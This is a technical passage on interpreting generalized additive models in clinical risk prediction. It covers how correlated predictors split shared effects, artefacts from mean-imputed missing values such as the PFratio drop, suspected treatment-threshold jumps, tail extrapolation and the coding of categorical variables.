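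Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define the exact case. Concurvity is perfect if some combination of functions that the learner can fit, plus a constant, adds up to zero for every patient without all of them being zero. Age, age at diagnosis and duration of diabetes come close to this, and the body mass index (BMI) is an exact example. BMI equals weight divided by height squared, so

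ln(BMI) − ln(weight) + 2 ln(height) = 0

If a model adds ln(BMI) to its BMI curve and adjusts its height and weight curves to compensate, no patient's prediction changes. However, the BMI curve now rises by an extra 0.69 log-odds between BMIs of 20 and 40, which is equivalent to doubling the odds.

A correlation table can fail to show concurvity. Siems and colleagues drew a variable x₁ from a normal distribution with mean zero and set x₂ to its absolute value. The two have zero correlation, but a GAM can reproduce x₂ exactly with a V-shaped curve for x₁. When the outcome was x₂, a NAM used both variables, and its two curves had a correlation of 0.92.

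### Two models that are hard to tell apart

Suppose that two kidney tests, x₁ and x₂, each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.95. Model A gives them slopes of 0.6 and 0. Model B gives them slopes of 0.3 and 0.3. For any patient, the difference between the two predictions is

0.6x₁ − (0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂) = 0.3(x₁ − x₂)

The variance of x₁ − x₂ is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.10, so the difference between the two models' predictions has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √0.10 = 0.095 log-odds. For each test, the difference between the models' contributions has a standard deviation of 0.3, about three times as large. A reader of model A would conclude that the second test is irrelevant, while a reader of model B would conclude that both tests matter equally.

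Accuracy barely distinguishes the two models. If model A is exactly right and about 10.9% of patients die, as in the pneumonia data, model B's expected log loss is higher by only about

½ × 0.109 × 0.891 × 0.095² ≈ 0.0004

In a test set with 15% of the pneumonia patients (about 2,130 people), the wrong model would have the lower loss about a quarter of the time.

### What more data can settle

With a correlation of 0.95, the right division exists and enough patients would reveal it. In an ordinary logistic regression on these two tests, the standard error of each slope is approximately

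1 / √(n × 0.109 × 0.891 × (1 − 0.95²))

With 1,000 patients, the standard error of each slope is 0.33, so the data cannot distinguish a slope of 0.6 from one of 0.3. With the 9,939 patients in a pneumonia training set, it is 0.10, which is usually enough to distinguish them. The sum of the two slopes is much easier to estimate, with a standard error of 0.10 in the smaller sample and 0.03 in the larger. Estimating each slope as precisely as with uncorrelated tests takes about ten times as many patients, or fifty times as many at a correlation of 0.99.

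Only patients whose two tests disagree provide information about how to divide the effect between the tests. Data from a second hospital where the tests are less correlated may therefore help more than data from additional patients at the first.

The slope is often the hardest part of a flexible curve to attribute to one test. If the two tests are jointly normal, their squares have a correlation of only 0.95² = 0.90, so a bend is easier to attribute than a straight trend.

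If the concurvity is exact, as with BMI, more data can't determine how to divide the effect, even if it comes from other hospitals. Different sets of curves add up to the same target, so it makes no sense to ask which learner recovered the right BMI curve. The analyst has to drop one of the variables or choose a rule for dividing the effect.

### How the fitting order decides the division

The order in which boosting updates the variables can act as such a rule. In the extreme case, a variable has an exact copy, and boosting alternates between the two with learning rate η, starting with the original. The original removes a share η of the error, the copy removes a share η of what is left, and so on. When no error remains, the original has received 1/(2 − η) of the effect. This share is 50.4% at the EBM's default rate of 0.015, almost an even split, and 100% at a rate of 1.

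For the two kidney tests, the result also depends on when training stops. The table uses a simplified form of boosting that adds small straight lines instead of trees and stops when the sum of the two slopes reaches 98% of its final value. The left column shows the slopes that fit the training data best.

| Best-fitting slopes | Rotation | Greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.32 and 0.27 | 0.59 and 0 |
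| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.31 and 0.27 | 0.49 and 0.09 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.29 and 0.29 | 0.29 and 0.29 |

Rotation returns nearly the same slopes in all three cases. It fits the sum of the slopes 39 times as fast as their difference, because x₁ + x₂ has 39 times the variance of x₁ − x₂ across patients. With a learning rate of 0.015, fitting the sum takes about 130 rounds, and fitting the difference takes more than 5,000. Early stopping usually ends training long before the difference is fitted, because the remaining improvement is too small to detect in the held-out patients. Two similar curves from a rotating learner are therefore weak evidence that the two variables matter equally.

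Greedy selection follows the training data more closely, which is an advantage if the data reflect the population. But with 1,000 patients, best-fitting slopes of 0.5 and 0.1 could easily come from a population in which both are 0.3. Greedy selection would then make a chance difference look real, while rotation would come close to the true slopes. A spline model can have the same problem, because its bending penalty does not apply to straight slopes.

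EBMs show this even split in practice. In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) trained an EBM on a million artificial cases with two identical variables, where the outcome depended only on the first. Each variable's curve received half of the effect. They then made the second variable gradually less similar to the first. Its share of the effect fell to almost zero once the two were unrelated, while their combined importance stayed constant.

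They call the even split a design choice of EBMs and describe training that rotates through the variables. The current default takes mostly greedy steps, so newer EBMs may split effects less evenly. Averaging many fits can also change the division. Di Cecco's tree model selects variables greedily within each of five bootstrap samples and relies on averaging to correct for this. The correction works if different variables are selected in different samples. If the same variable is always selected, even by a small margin, the average is as one-sided as each fit.

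### Measuring how widely a model spreads its effects

Chang and colleagues measured this tendency with a score they call feature density. They start with only a fitted model's intercept and record the test error. Then they add back the model's curves one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces error on the validation patients, and record the test error again. The score is the area under the graph of these test errors, scaled so that the initial error is 100 and the final error is 0. It is close to 0 if a few curves account for nearly all of the reduction in error, and close to 50 if all curves contribute about equally.

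| Dataset | Variables | EBM | EBM-BF | XGB-L2 | XGBoost | Spline | FLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 17 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 20.5 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 18.8 |
| MIMIC-III | 57 | 20.7 | 14.8 | 21.2 | 18.7 | 21.6 | 18.6 |
| Pneumonia | 46 | 29.7 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 25.3 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| SUPPORT2 | 29 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 13.0 | 12.6 | 11.4 |

The EBM with rotation has a higher density than the greedy EBM-BF on all four datasets. The gap is widest on pneumonia and MIMIC-III, which have the most variables and so probably the most opportunities for one variable to substitute for another. XGB-L2, which uses a randomly chosen variable for each tree, has a higher density than greedy XGBoost on every dataset except SUPPORT2. The spline's rank is inconsistent, with the highest density on MIMIC-III and the lowest on pneumonia.

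Density describes how a model divides effects among variables. It can't show whether that division is right, so a high density doesn't mean that more variables truly matter. In the kidney example, models A and B make almost the same predictions, but A reaches its lowest error after one curve, while B still has about a quarter of its removable squared error left at that point.

### When a sparse model drops a variable that matters to few people

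A model that concentrates an effect on a few variables can harm people for whom an omitted variable matters. Chang and colleagues give the example of a rare disease. A model that ignores the disease can be accurate overall and still predict poorly for patients who have it.

They tested this idea outside medicine, on the COMPAS data, which record whether 6,172 defendants in Florida reoffended. The EBM showed a clear effect of race, while EBM-BF showed almost none. The table gives each model's log loss by group, along with that of an EBM trained without race.

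| Group | People | EBM | EBM-BF | EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | 0.587 |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.591 |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | 0.544 |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.579 |

The greedy model's loss is 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, but that group has only 31 people, and one or two of them could account for the whole gap. The difference of 0.03 per person adds up to 0.93 across the group, while a single prediction of 10% for someone who did reoffend adds 2.3 to the total loss. For the 11 Native American defendants, the greedy model did better.

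Chang and colleagues found stronger evidence in US census data, where the task was to predict high incomes. Removing race from the EBM raised the overall loss by only 0.15%, but raised it by 5.6% for a group of 311 Native American people. Comparing EBM with EBM-BF is less informative on these data because the greedy model's loss was 5.3% higher overall, so the division of effects can't be the only reason for the difference.

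### How to detect a shared effect

Siems and colleagues measure concurvity by taking each pair of fitted curves, calculating the correlation between their contributions across patients, and averaging the absolute values:

R = average of |corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs i < j

This works for any learner, whereas the concurvity measures in the mgcv package are specific to splines. However, R describes the fitted model rather than the data. Models A and B have the same predictors, but R is 0.95 for model B and effectively zero for model A, whose second curve is flat. A sparse model can therefore have a low R because it has given a shared effect to one variable.

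The average can also hide a strongly correlated pair. The 46 pneumonia variables form 1,035 pairs, so one pair with a correlation of 0.95 adds less than 0.001 to R. Looking at the largest correlations individually is better. An analyst can also fit an additive model that predicts one variable's contribution, fⱼ(xⱼ), from all the other variables. An R² near 1 means the others could replace nearly all of that contribution. This check also detects relations among three or more variables, such as BMI, weight and height.

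Another test is to **drop one predictor and refit the model**. If the analyst removes the first kidney test, the slope of the second rises from 0 to 0.57 if model A describes the true risk, and from 0.3 to 0.585 if model B does. A large change in the remaining curve reveals a shared effect, but the slope ends near 0.6 under both models, so the refit does not show which test the effect belonged to. The loss of accuracy after removing a predictor is more informative in principle, but it may be too small to measure.

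The easiest check is to add the correlated predictors' curves, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), for each patient under both models and compare the sums. If x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed, the mean absolute difference between models A and B is 0.24 log-odds for each curve but only 0.08 for the sum. Most of the difference then comes from how the models divide the effect between x₁ and x₂, so the sum is safer to interpret than either curve alone.

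Bosschieter and colleagues use this sum to measure the importance of a group of variables, averaging |f₁(x₁) + … + f_k(x_k)| over patients. The measure requires no refitting and cannot exceed the sum of the individual importances. If the curves of correlated variables cancel each other, the group's importance can be lower than that of a single member.

Among 105,336 patients who had a hip replacement, a group of variables about patients' neighbourhoods, such as income, education and internet access, was by this measure about eight times as important as race for predicting death within 90 days. The group was also more important than age and sex combined, although each of its variables was weak individually. In a study of depressive symptoms in 521 adolescents, life events and trauma was the most important group by the same measure, but only five of its variables were among the 20 most important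 individual variables.

The hip result needs some caution because only about 316 patients (0.3%) died, and random errors in many small curves can add up to some apparent importance.

### Penalizing correlated curves

Siems and colleagues also use R to change the fit. They train a NAM to minimise

prediction error + λR

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one test, the outcome was equal to x₁, and x₂ was a second variable with no effect of its own. With x₁ and x₂ identical, an ordinary NAM used both and the penalised NAM used only one, which depended on the random starting weights. With a correlation of 0.9, the penalised NAM chose x₁ more often than x₂. The penalty therefore helped to find the true predictor when the data contained some evidence about it.

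They then tried the penalty on six real datasets, among them MIMIC-II, MIMIC-III and SUPPORT2. Weak to moderate penalties reduced R on all of them without much loss of accuracy. Their detailed results are for California house prices, where the penalty reduced R from about 0.2 to 0.05. The curves for population and number of households, which were large and mostly cancelled each other out without the penalty, became nearly flat. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other variables, stayed almost the same.

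This improvement raised the average test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. A loss of that size would be hard to accept on the large clinical datasets, where the best learners' AUCs differ by less than 1%.

Flattening a curve without removing it also doesn't lower R, because correlation doesn't depend on how steep the curve is. For two straight lines with slopes of 0.3, shrinking one slope to 0.01 leaves R at 0.95. The NAM can lower R only by removing one of the variables or by bending a curve into a shape that is uncorrelated with the other. If both kidney tests truly have a slope of 0.3, a strong penalty would push the NAM towards slopes of about 0.585 and 0, or 0 and 0.585. The two versions would predict almost equally well, so which one the NAM learns could depend on chance.

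In the housing results, the penalty made the importance of most variables more consistent across 60 random starts. But for correlated pairs such as longitude and latitude, the importances fell into two clusters, probably because different runs relied on different variables. Two learners with this penalty could therefore disagree more than two learners without it.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to all methods that select one set of variables. They use an artificial dataset with seven variables in which the outcome is

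Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

X₅ is itself X₃² plus a little noise, so X₃⁶ is a close substitute for X₅³. They fitted NAMs to two sets of three variables and to all seven, with five random seeds each:

| Variables | Test error (RMSE) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.539 | 0.009 |

The correct set of three has a slightly lower error than the one with the substitute, but the difference is about as large as the variation between seeds. With unlimited data the difference would be even smaller, since the noise in Y alone gives an error of 0.500 and using X₃ instead of X₅ would raise it only to about 0.5025. A method that returns only one of these sets gives a clear and stable answer but doesn't show that the other works almost as well. Zhang and colleagues prefer to show experts several models that are about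 equally accurate.

Their other example tests whether uncorrelated curves are easy to interpret. The function is

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

and the two variables have a correlation of 0.9. As Zhang and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the NAM's curves became less correlated but remained related in a nonlinear way, so the separate contribution of each variable was still unclear. They suggest penalties that also detect nonlinear dependence. These would remove more of the overlap, but they still wouldn't show which variable deserves the effect.

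Zhang and colleagues also point out that both individual effects in this function slope downwards, but this depends on treating min(x₁, x₂) as a pure interaction. The minimum of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, so it contains an upward slope of 0.5 for each variable. Purification moves that slope into the individual effects, making both slopes +0.4, so a GAM with rising curves would be right. The example is good evidence that zero correlation does not separate two effects, but not that rising curves are a mistake.

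### Masked training

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, try to stabilise the curves by changing the training task. At each step, their method hides a random subset of the variables. The model adds up the curves of the visible variables, and training moves this sum towards the best prediction possible from those variables alone. Each curve therefore has to be useful in many combinations and can't depend on another curve to cancel its errors.

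Enouen and Liu trained five ordinary additive models and five masked ones on a version of the MIMIC data with 30 variables. The ordinary models averaged 91.1% accuracy and the masked ones 91.3%, and the masked models' curves varied less. Enouen and Liu assume that correlations in the data cause much of the extra variation in the ordinary models, but they did not test this. They could have checked, for example, whether the variation was largest for the most correlated variables.

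The accuracies are also less informative than they look. If the outcome was about as rare as death in the MIMIC datasets described earlier, a model that always predicted survival would be right 88% to 90% of the time.

A more basic problem is that masked training, like the feature dropout in NAMformer, pulls the curves towards marginal effects. If model A is true, training pulls the slope of the second kidney test towards 0.57 whenever the first is hidden. The final curves are a compromise between many prediction tasks, each with different features hidden.

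Enouen and Liu work out an example in which the difference is exact. The outcome is x + xy, where x and y are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The curve for y in the additive target is

0.4(y² − 1)

which treats high and low values of y alike. If y is the only visible variable, the best prediction follows the curve

0.5y + 0.5(y² − 1)

which includes an upward trend that y borrows from x. At y = 2, the heights are 1.2 and 2.5. In their simulation, a masked model that also had a term for the pair learned the curve with the trend. Masked models may therefore agree closely with one another and still differ from a GAM that has recovered its target perfectly.

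### Mathematical rules for a unique division

*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead removes from a variable's curve everything that the other variables can predict. Under exact concurvity, this eliminates the part that could be assigned arbitrarily to either curve, so the remainder, which the paper calls the residual effect, is unique. However, the procedure also removes any real effect that the variable shares with the others. In the kidney example, it would remove about 90% of the variance of the first test's contribution. Because the concurvity there is only approximate, models A and B would still disagree about the rest, with slopes of 0.6 and 0.3.

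The generalized functional ANOVA, the theory behind purification, splits any function into a unique set of terms, but equally accurate models can still divide an effect differently between correlated predictors. Ferrere and colleagues describe its central condition, hierarchical orthogonality, which keeps single-variable effects out of the pairwise terms. When two variables are correlated, this condition does not require their curves to be uncorrelated.

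When the model is already a GAM, the decomposition therefore returns the model's own centred curves. It gives slopes of 0.6 and 0 for model A, and 0.3 and 0.3 for model B. Each result is the unique decomposition of that model's predictions, and the two models' predictions differ slightly. The method cannot reconcile two learners that have divided an effect differently, because it has no information about which set of predictions is closer to the truth.

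## Sudden jumps, smooth curves and thin data

Learners can draw different curves even for a variable that is unrelated to all the others. The additive target has only one centred curve for such a variable, so if two learners' curves differ, at least one is wrong. The curves differ partly because each algorithm fits some shapes more easily than others. A spline's penalty discourages sudden jumps, while a tree learner has to build even a gentle slope out of small jumps. These tendencies matter little with enough patients, but there are often too few patients at extreme values.

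One sudden jump in MIMIC-II clearly comes from how the records were prepared, and several others may come from medical treatment or the algorithm.

### Missing oxygen measurements

The PFratio measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen into the blood. Low values mean the lungs work poorly, and predicted risk falls as the ratio rises. But the EBM's curve also drops sharply at 332 and rises again just above it, and no medical explanation fits such a narrow drop.

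The cause is missing data. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, report that 60% of the patients had no measurement. Doctors can pinch a patient's fingertip and watch how quickly the colour returns, and if it returns quickly, they don't bother to measure the ratio. Whoever prepared the data then filled each gap with the average of the measured values. In a dataset of 24,508 patients, this puts about 14,700 relatively healthy people at a single, mediocre value. (Chen and colleagues give the average as 323.6 instead of 332, so the versions of the data may differ slightly.)

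Chang and colleagues found the sharp drop in the EBM and FLAM curves but not in the spline curve. The spline must also assign this large group a low risk, but because it bends gradually, it lowers the risk on either side too. This distorts its curve from 300 to 600, so it underestimates the risk of patients with measured values in that range.

*NODE-GAM* (2021), which presents a GAM built from trainable decision trees, describes the same drop at 332 and another between 400 and 500. The second drop fits clinical guidelines, which treat values above 400 as healthy. The spline's broad dip covers both drops, so a reader can't tell the plausible medical pattern from the error in the records.

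The narrow drop also appears in Agarwal and colleagues' NAM and, at about 325, in GAMformer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that GAMformer could detect such artefacts better than earlier GAMs, but the EBM in the same plot also has the drop.

The curves that show the drop describe the dataset correctly but are unsafe for some patients. Someone with a measured ratio of 325 has impaired lungs, yet these models assign that person the same low risk as people whose blood oxygen looked good enough that no one measured it. The spline makes a similar error over a wider range of values.

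Accuracy gives little warning of this, because the prediction suits the 60% of patients without a measurement.

### Finding and repairing filled-in values

According to Agarwal and colleagues, the sign of this problem is a jump exactly at the variable's average, where the risk moves to the level of healthy patients. Filling in missing values with the average doesn't change the average, so an analyst can calculate it from the filled column without knowing which values are real.

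Chen and colleagues automated the search. Their program calculates how sharply an EBM's curve turns at each bin, marks the most extreme 5% of bins, and checks whether the bin containing the variable's average is among them. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous variables in MIMIC-II. Some bins will always fall in the most extreme 5%, so a flag is a reason to inspect the records but doesn't prove there is an error. The method also needs a learner that can fit a narrow spike, which rules out most splines.

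Redrawing the PFratio curve by hand can't fix it, because patients with a real value near the average and patients with no value share the same point on the curve, and no single height is right for both. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values their own code, such as −1.

Coding missing values as −1 works for trees, which can separate −1 from the real values with one split. A spline would treat −1 as a very low ratio and blend the healthy unmeasured patients with the sickest measured ones. A separate yes-or-no variable for missingness avoids this. But if the filled-in averages stay in the PFratio column, the new variable and the bin at 332 identify almost the same patients. An EBM that rotates through the variables may then split the effect between them and leave part of the drop in the curve. The cleanest solution for any learner is to apply the PFratio curve only to patients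 with a measurement and give everyone else a single constant.

More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values can make the curves worse. Chen and colleagues tried MissForest, which uses random forests to predict each missing value from the other variables, and a method that averages the values of the most similar patients. Both gave unmeasured patients PFratios that were probably too low and spread them over the range from 0 to 800. This lowered the predicted risk for people who really had low ratios. Both methods also produced many small spikes in the EBM's curve for urea.

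The reason a value is missing can also matter. In US birth records, Chen and colleagues found that babies had a clearly raised risk of death if the mother had not answered a question about smoking, but a slightly below-average risk if the form had not included the question. A single code for "missing" would merge these groups. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) presents M-GAM, an additive model that handles missing values directly and can distinguish several reasons for them.

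### Dips in the blood pressure curve

The jumps in the systolic blood pressure curve are harder to explain. The EBM's predicted risk generally rises at high pressures, but it dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors use these values as treatment thresholds. A patient just above 175 would then get more aggressive treatment than one just below, and could be less likely to die despite the higher pressure.

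Whether an analyst sees these dips depends on the learner:

| Learner | Narrow PFratio drop | Blood pressure dips |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | Yes | Yes |
| XGBoost with depth-one trees | Yes | Yes |
| FLAM | Yes | No |
| Spline | No, a broad distortion | No |

FLAM probably draws the dip for patients with a filled-in PFratio but not the dips in blood pressure because far fewer patients have a blood pressure near 200. Its penalty shrinks a dip more when fewer patients are in it. The shrinkage is negligible for the 14,700 patients with a filled-in PFratio, but it can remove a dip near 200 entirely. FLAM's flat curve there is therefore weak evidence that the dips are false.

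### The case for trusting the jumps

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* argues in the most detail that such jumps reflect treatment. The study fitted EBMs to pneumonia records collected from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and to three versions of the MIMIC intensive-care data. The newest, MIMIC-IV, covers 76,540 hospital stays.

In the pneumonia data, risk rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure falls below 80. Risk also climbs steeply as blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, goes from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays level from 40 to 80. Without treatment, risk would probably rise smoothly with blood urea nitrogen, so the study attributes the sudden change to treatments that doctors start at particular values.

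The MIMIC data show how such patterns changed over time, and for two variables the study also examined treatment records:

| Variable | Pattern in the risk of death | Pattern in treatment (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 in MIMIC-II, much weaker in later data | Not examined |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55 and 60 that fade over time; one at 80 persists | Not examined |
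| Sodium | Falls from 150 upwards in all three versions | More water and electrolyte replacement |
| Creatinine | In MIMIC-IV, highest at 3–5 mg/dL, then falls sharply | Continuous dialysis increases sharply at 3 and 6 |

The treatment records are the best evidence here because they don't depend on how the EBM fits its mortality curves. Patients with sodium above 155 are more seriously ill than patients at 145 but have a lower predicted risk. More intensive treatment is a plausible reason, as with asthma, so using this curve to decide who needs care would be just as unsafe.

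The study also simulated treatment decisions and found that a badly placed threshold produces a sudden jump in observed risk if doctors follow it strictly, and a hump if they follow it loosely. A spline can draw a broad hump, so if a spline and a tree learner both showed a pattern like the one in creatinine, their agreement would be useful evidence. A spline's failure to show a narrow dip is only weak evidence against the dip.

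The study tests for a jump by replacing the step in the curve with a straight line and comparing how probable the observed deaths are under each version. This comparison favours the step if it uses the same deaths that the EBM used to place the step, so it is more convincing on patients whose data were not used to fit the model.

The evidence for a jump at a particular value is also narrower than the number of datasets suggests. Every curve in the study comes from an EBM, and all three MIMIC versions come from one hospital. MIMIC-III extends MIMIC-II and contains many of the same patients. The treatment records cover sodium and creatinine, so they don't show that anything changes at a blood pressure of 175, 200 or 225.

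### The case against

A simulation by Chang and colleagues weakens their own explanation of the blood pressure dips. In the recovery test, they simulated outcomes from a known smooth curve, but the EBM and XGBoost still fitted a drop at 175 as well as the false jump at 225. Both values are among the three supposed treatment thresholds.

Some feature of the blood pressure data, such as a gap in the readings or a small group of unusual patients, may lead tree learners to place steps at those values. Real treatment effects could still exist at the same values. The dips in the real data would be better evidence of such effects if they were much deeper than those in the simulation, but Chang and colleagues don't compare their sizes.

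Yang and colleagues object to EBM curves more generally. They simulated 10,000 cases with smooth true effects and 100 variables, most of them irrelevant. The EBM recovered the approximate shape of the important effects, but its curves had sudden jumps that the true effects did not have. They warn that outliers and noise can make this worse, and prefer neural networks because their curves are continuous.

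A continuous curve is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate, and it could have hidden the error in the PFratio column. Yang and colleagues expect their network to predict better when the true curves are smooth, and the EBM to do better when they are stepped.

*ParamBoost* (2026) can test the effect of this choice within a single algorithm. It uses boosting to fit curves made of cubic pieces. By default, each piece can have its own constant term, so the curve can jump where two pieces meet. If the analyst requires one constant for the whole curve, the jumps disappear. Also requiring a single linear term and a single quadratic term makes the slope and curvature continuous. An analyst can fit the model with and without jumps and compare the log loss on held-out patients near the suspected threshold, because the loss over all patients would hardly change if the dip affects only a few.

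### Checking a suspicious jump

Event rates in narrow bins are a good first check because they don't depend on the choice of learner. But raw rates can mislead if patients just above a threshold also differ in age or diagnosis from those just below it, so it is better to compare the observed deaths with the number that a model with a smooth curve predicts for the same patients.

Suppose 150 patients have a systolic pressure between 175 and 179. The smooth model predicts 24 deaths, but only 15 patients died. The risk is then 10% instead of 16%, a dip of 0.54 log-odds. By chance alone, the number of deaths would vary with a standard deviation of about

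√(150 × 0.16 × 0.84) = 4.5

The shortfall of nine deaths is therefore two standard deviations. That might look convincing for a threshold doctors named in advance. But if an analyst searches 20 bins for each of 13 variables, about 12 of the 260 bins will be that far off by chance.

The next check is to refit the model with the missing values kept separate. A jump that came from filled-in averages should then disappear. Moving the bin edges by two or three units also helps. If risk really changes at 175, the jump should stay as close to 175 as the new edges allow. A jump that follows the edges probably comes from the binning.

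To check whether a jump depends on a few patients, an analyst can refit the learner on bootstrap samples and count how often the jump appears at about the same value. The single-fit confidence bands in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* can't replace this check, because the proof behind them assumes that the true curve has no sudden jumps.

A jump can appear in every bootstrap sample and still come from the algorithm. A further test, suggested by the simulation by Chang and colleagues, would be to fit a smooth model, use it to generate a few hundred sets of artificial outcomes for the real patients, and fit the tree learner to each set. If dips as deep as the one in the real data often appear near 175, that dip can be explained without a treatment threshold.

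A jump in a shape function can also be checked against other models with nearly the same loss. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to approximate the set of such models, called the Rashomon set, and sample from it. One of the paper's curves for the PFratio had a deep dip near 330. Of 10,000 sampled models, 7,012 had a downward jump at the same place, and some of the others had an upward jump there.

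The bin with the dip held only 0.012% of the patients, or about three of the 24,508 in the dataset. It can't be the group with filled-in values, which includes most of the patients, even though the dip looks like the familiar effect of missing values. With so few people in the bin, the curve can move far in either direction there without much effect on the loss. The 70% figure is the share of the models sampled by Zhong and colleagues that have the dip, not the probability that the dip is real.

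Finally, a second dataset should come from a different hospital, ideally one with different treatment rules. A jump caused by a treatment threshold should move if that hospital uses a different threshold, and a jump caused by filling in missing values with the average should move to the new average. If the hospital records treatments, the analyst can check whether treatment use changes at the same value as the risk.

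### What happens in the tails

At very high or low values, the learner's built-in assumptions often determine most of the curve. A spline's penalty doesn't apply to straight lines, so where patients are scarce the curve tends to keep its existing slope. A tree learner's curve stays flat beyond its last split. If a spline rises by 0.03 log-odds per unit from 30 to 80, it adds 1.5 log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. A tree learner whose last split is at 30 adds nothing over the same range. If only a few patients have values between 30 and 80, there may be too little data to tell which curve is closer to the truth.

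Chang and colleagues warn that splines extrapolate too confidently where data are thin. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the spline's predicted risk grows strongly with a defendant's length of stay, while FLAM's curve is flat.

A spline can also underestimate risk. High bilirubin is a sign of liver or bile duct problems, and in MIMIC-II the risk rises quickly once bilirubin exceeds 2. At a value of 80, the spline predicts a much lower risk than an EBM and two versions of NODE-GAM do. *NODE-GAM* attributes this to the spline's smoothness and considers the low risk unlikely to be true. Medical knowledge supports that view, but the agreement among the other three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are built from trees.

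With tree learners, a few unusual people can create a step in the curve before the last split. In data from a bank's marketing campaign, Yang and colleagues found large fluctuations in the EBM's age curve above 80 and could see no reason for them.

In MIMIC-II, NODE-GAM's predicted risk rises slightly for patients under 20. The paper suggests that young people are usually healthy, so those in intensive care must be especially ill. That may be right, but it is easy to invent a reason for a pattern, and chance variation among a few young patients could produce the same rise.

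### Marking where a curve has support

A plot should show how patients are distributed along the axis. Mueller and colleagues draw the density of the data above each curve, and *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* puts a tick on the axis for every ten patients, but neither gives the number of patients needed to trust the curve.

One simple rule uses the standard error of the log-odds in a group of n patients with risk p, which is about

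1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

At a risk of 12%, a standard error of 0.25 requires about 150 patients, 18 of whom die. A standard error of 0.10 requires about 950. The analyst chooses a limit on the standard error and a narrow window, such as 5 mmHg on either side of each blood pressure value, and counts the patients inside the window. The analyst can then draw the curve as a solid line where there are enough patients, dash it where there are fewer, and omit it where there are none. This method doesn't account for correlated variables, which can make a curve uncertain even where there are many patients.

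The count should include only measured values. Otherwise the PFratio curve would seem best supported at 332, where most of the patients have no measurement.

Gaps can also occur in the middle of a curve. The heart rate curve for the pneumonia data has a flat stretch across the normal range, because normal rates are recorded as zero. Chen and colleagues found that the EBM adds 0.22 to the log-odds throughout this gap, but −0.04 for the 91% of patients whose rate is recorded as zero. If a hospital began to enter normal heart rates, the model's predicted odds of death for those patients would rise by about 30%. Editing the curve can solve this problem, unlike the one with the PFratio, because no measured patients lie in the gap. Chen and colleagues lowered that part of the curve to about the level of the patients recorded as zero.

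## How the coding of categories changes the curves

Smoothers and tree learners both treat neighbouring values as similar. That is reasonable for blood pressure, but admission type has no natural order. Analysts have to choose how to code such a variable, and often they leave it to the software's default. Some of the differences that coding creates between curves disappear once every model is on the same scale, but others change the predictions, mostly for patients in rare categories.

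### Four codings and the software defaults

Statisticians call the possible values of a categorical variable its levels. They can enter a GAM in four ways:

- As one unordered (nominal) variable. Each level has its own height, and no level is next to another.
- As ordered numbers, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, which the learner treats like a measurement.
- As one yes/no column per level, known as one-hot coding. Each column has its own shape function with two heights. Analysts often leave out the column for one level, the reference.
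- As a share of GAMformer's 64 bins. Mueller and colleagues distribute the levels over the bins in proportion to their frequency, so a level with half of the patients gets about 32 bins.

The table shows what common software does. NodeGAM, the package for NODE-GAM, also includes ready-made versions of several other learners.

| Learner | Coding |
|---|---|
| EBM in InterpretML | One unordered variable, if the software recognises it as a category |
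| EBM in the comparison by Chang and colleagues | One number per level |
| EBM in NodeGAM | One number per level by default, with a one-hot version available |
| XGBoost with depth-one trees | One column per level in the comparison; NodeGAM offers both |
| Spline GAM, FLAM and logistic regression | One column per level |
| GAMformer | 64 bins, shared out by frequency |

According to InterpretML's *EBM Internals*, the software infers each variable's type unless the user specifies it. In the guide's example, it classifies a column of country names as nominal and a column of numbers as continuous. If a hospital stores admission type as 0, 1 and 2, the software may treat it as continuous, so setting the type explicitly is safer. Users can also list the levels in order, for example "low", "medium" and "high".

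The treatment of nominal variables has also changed. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret* lists a new method for splitting categories in version 0.6.9, from 6 January 2025, along with three new settings. InterpretML gives default values for these settings but says that they still need investigation. EBMs fitted with versions from before and after this release may therefore differ on categorical variables even if the user's settings are the same.

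### One model, several pictures

Suppose a hospital has four admission types, and a model estimates their effects relative to planned admissions, which have an effect of 0. The other three types make up 30%, 15% and 5% of patients and have effects of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2. Centring subtracts the average effect over patients, 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.315, from all four effects, so the effect of planned admissions changes from 0 to −0.315.

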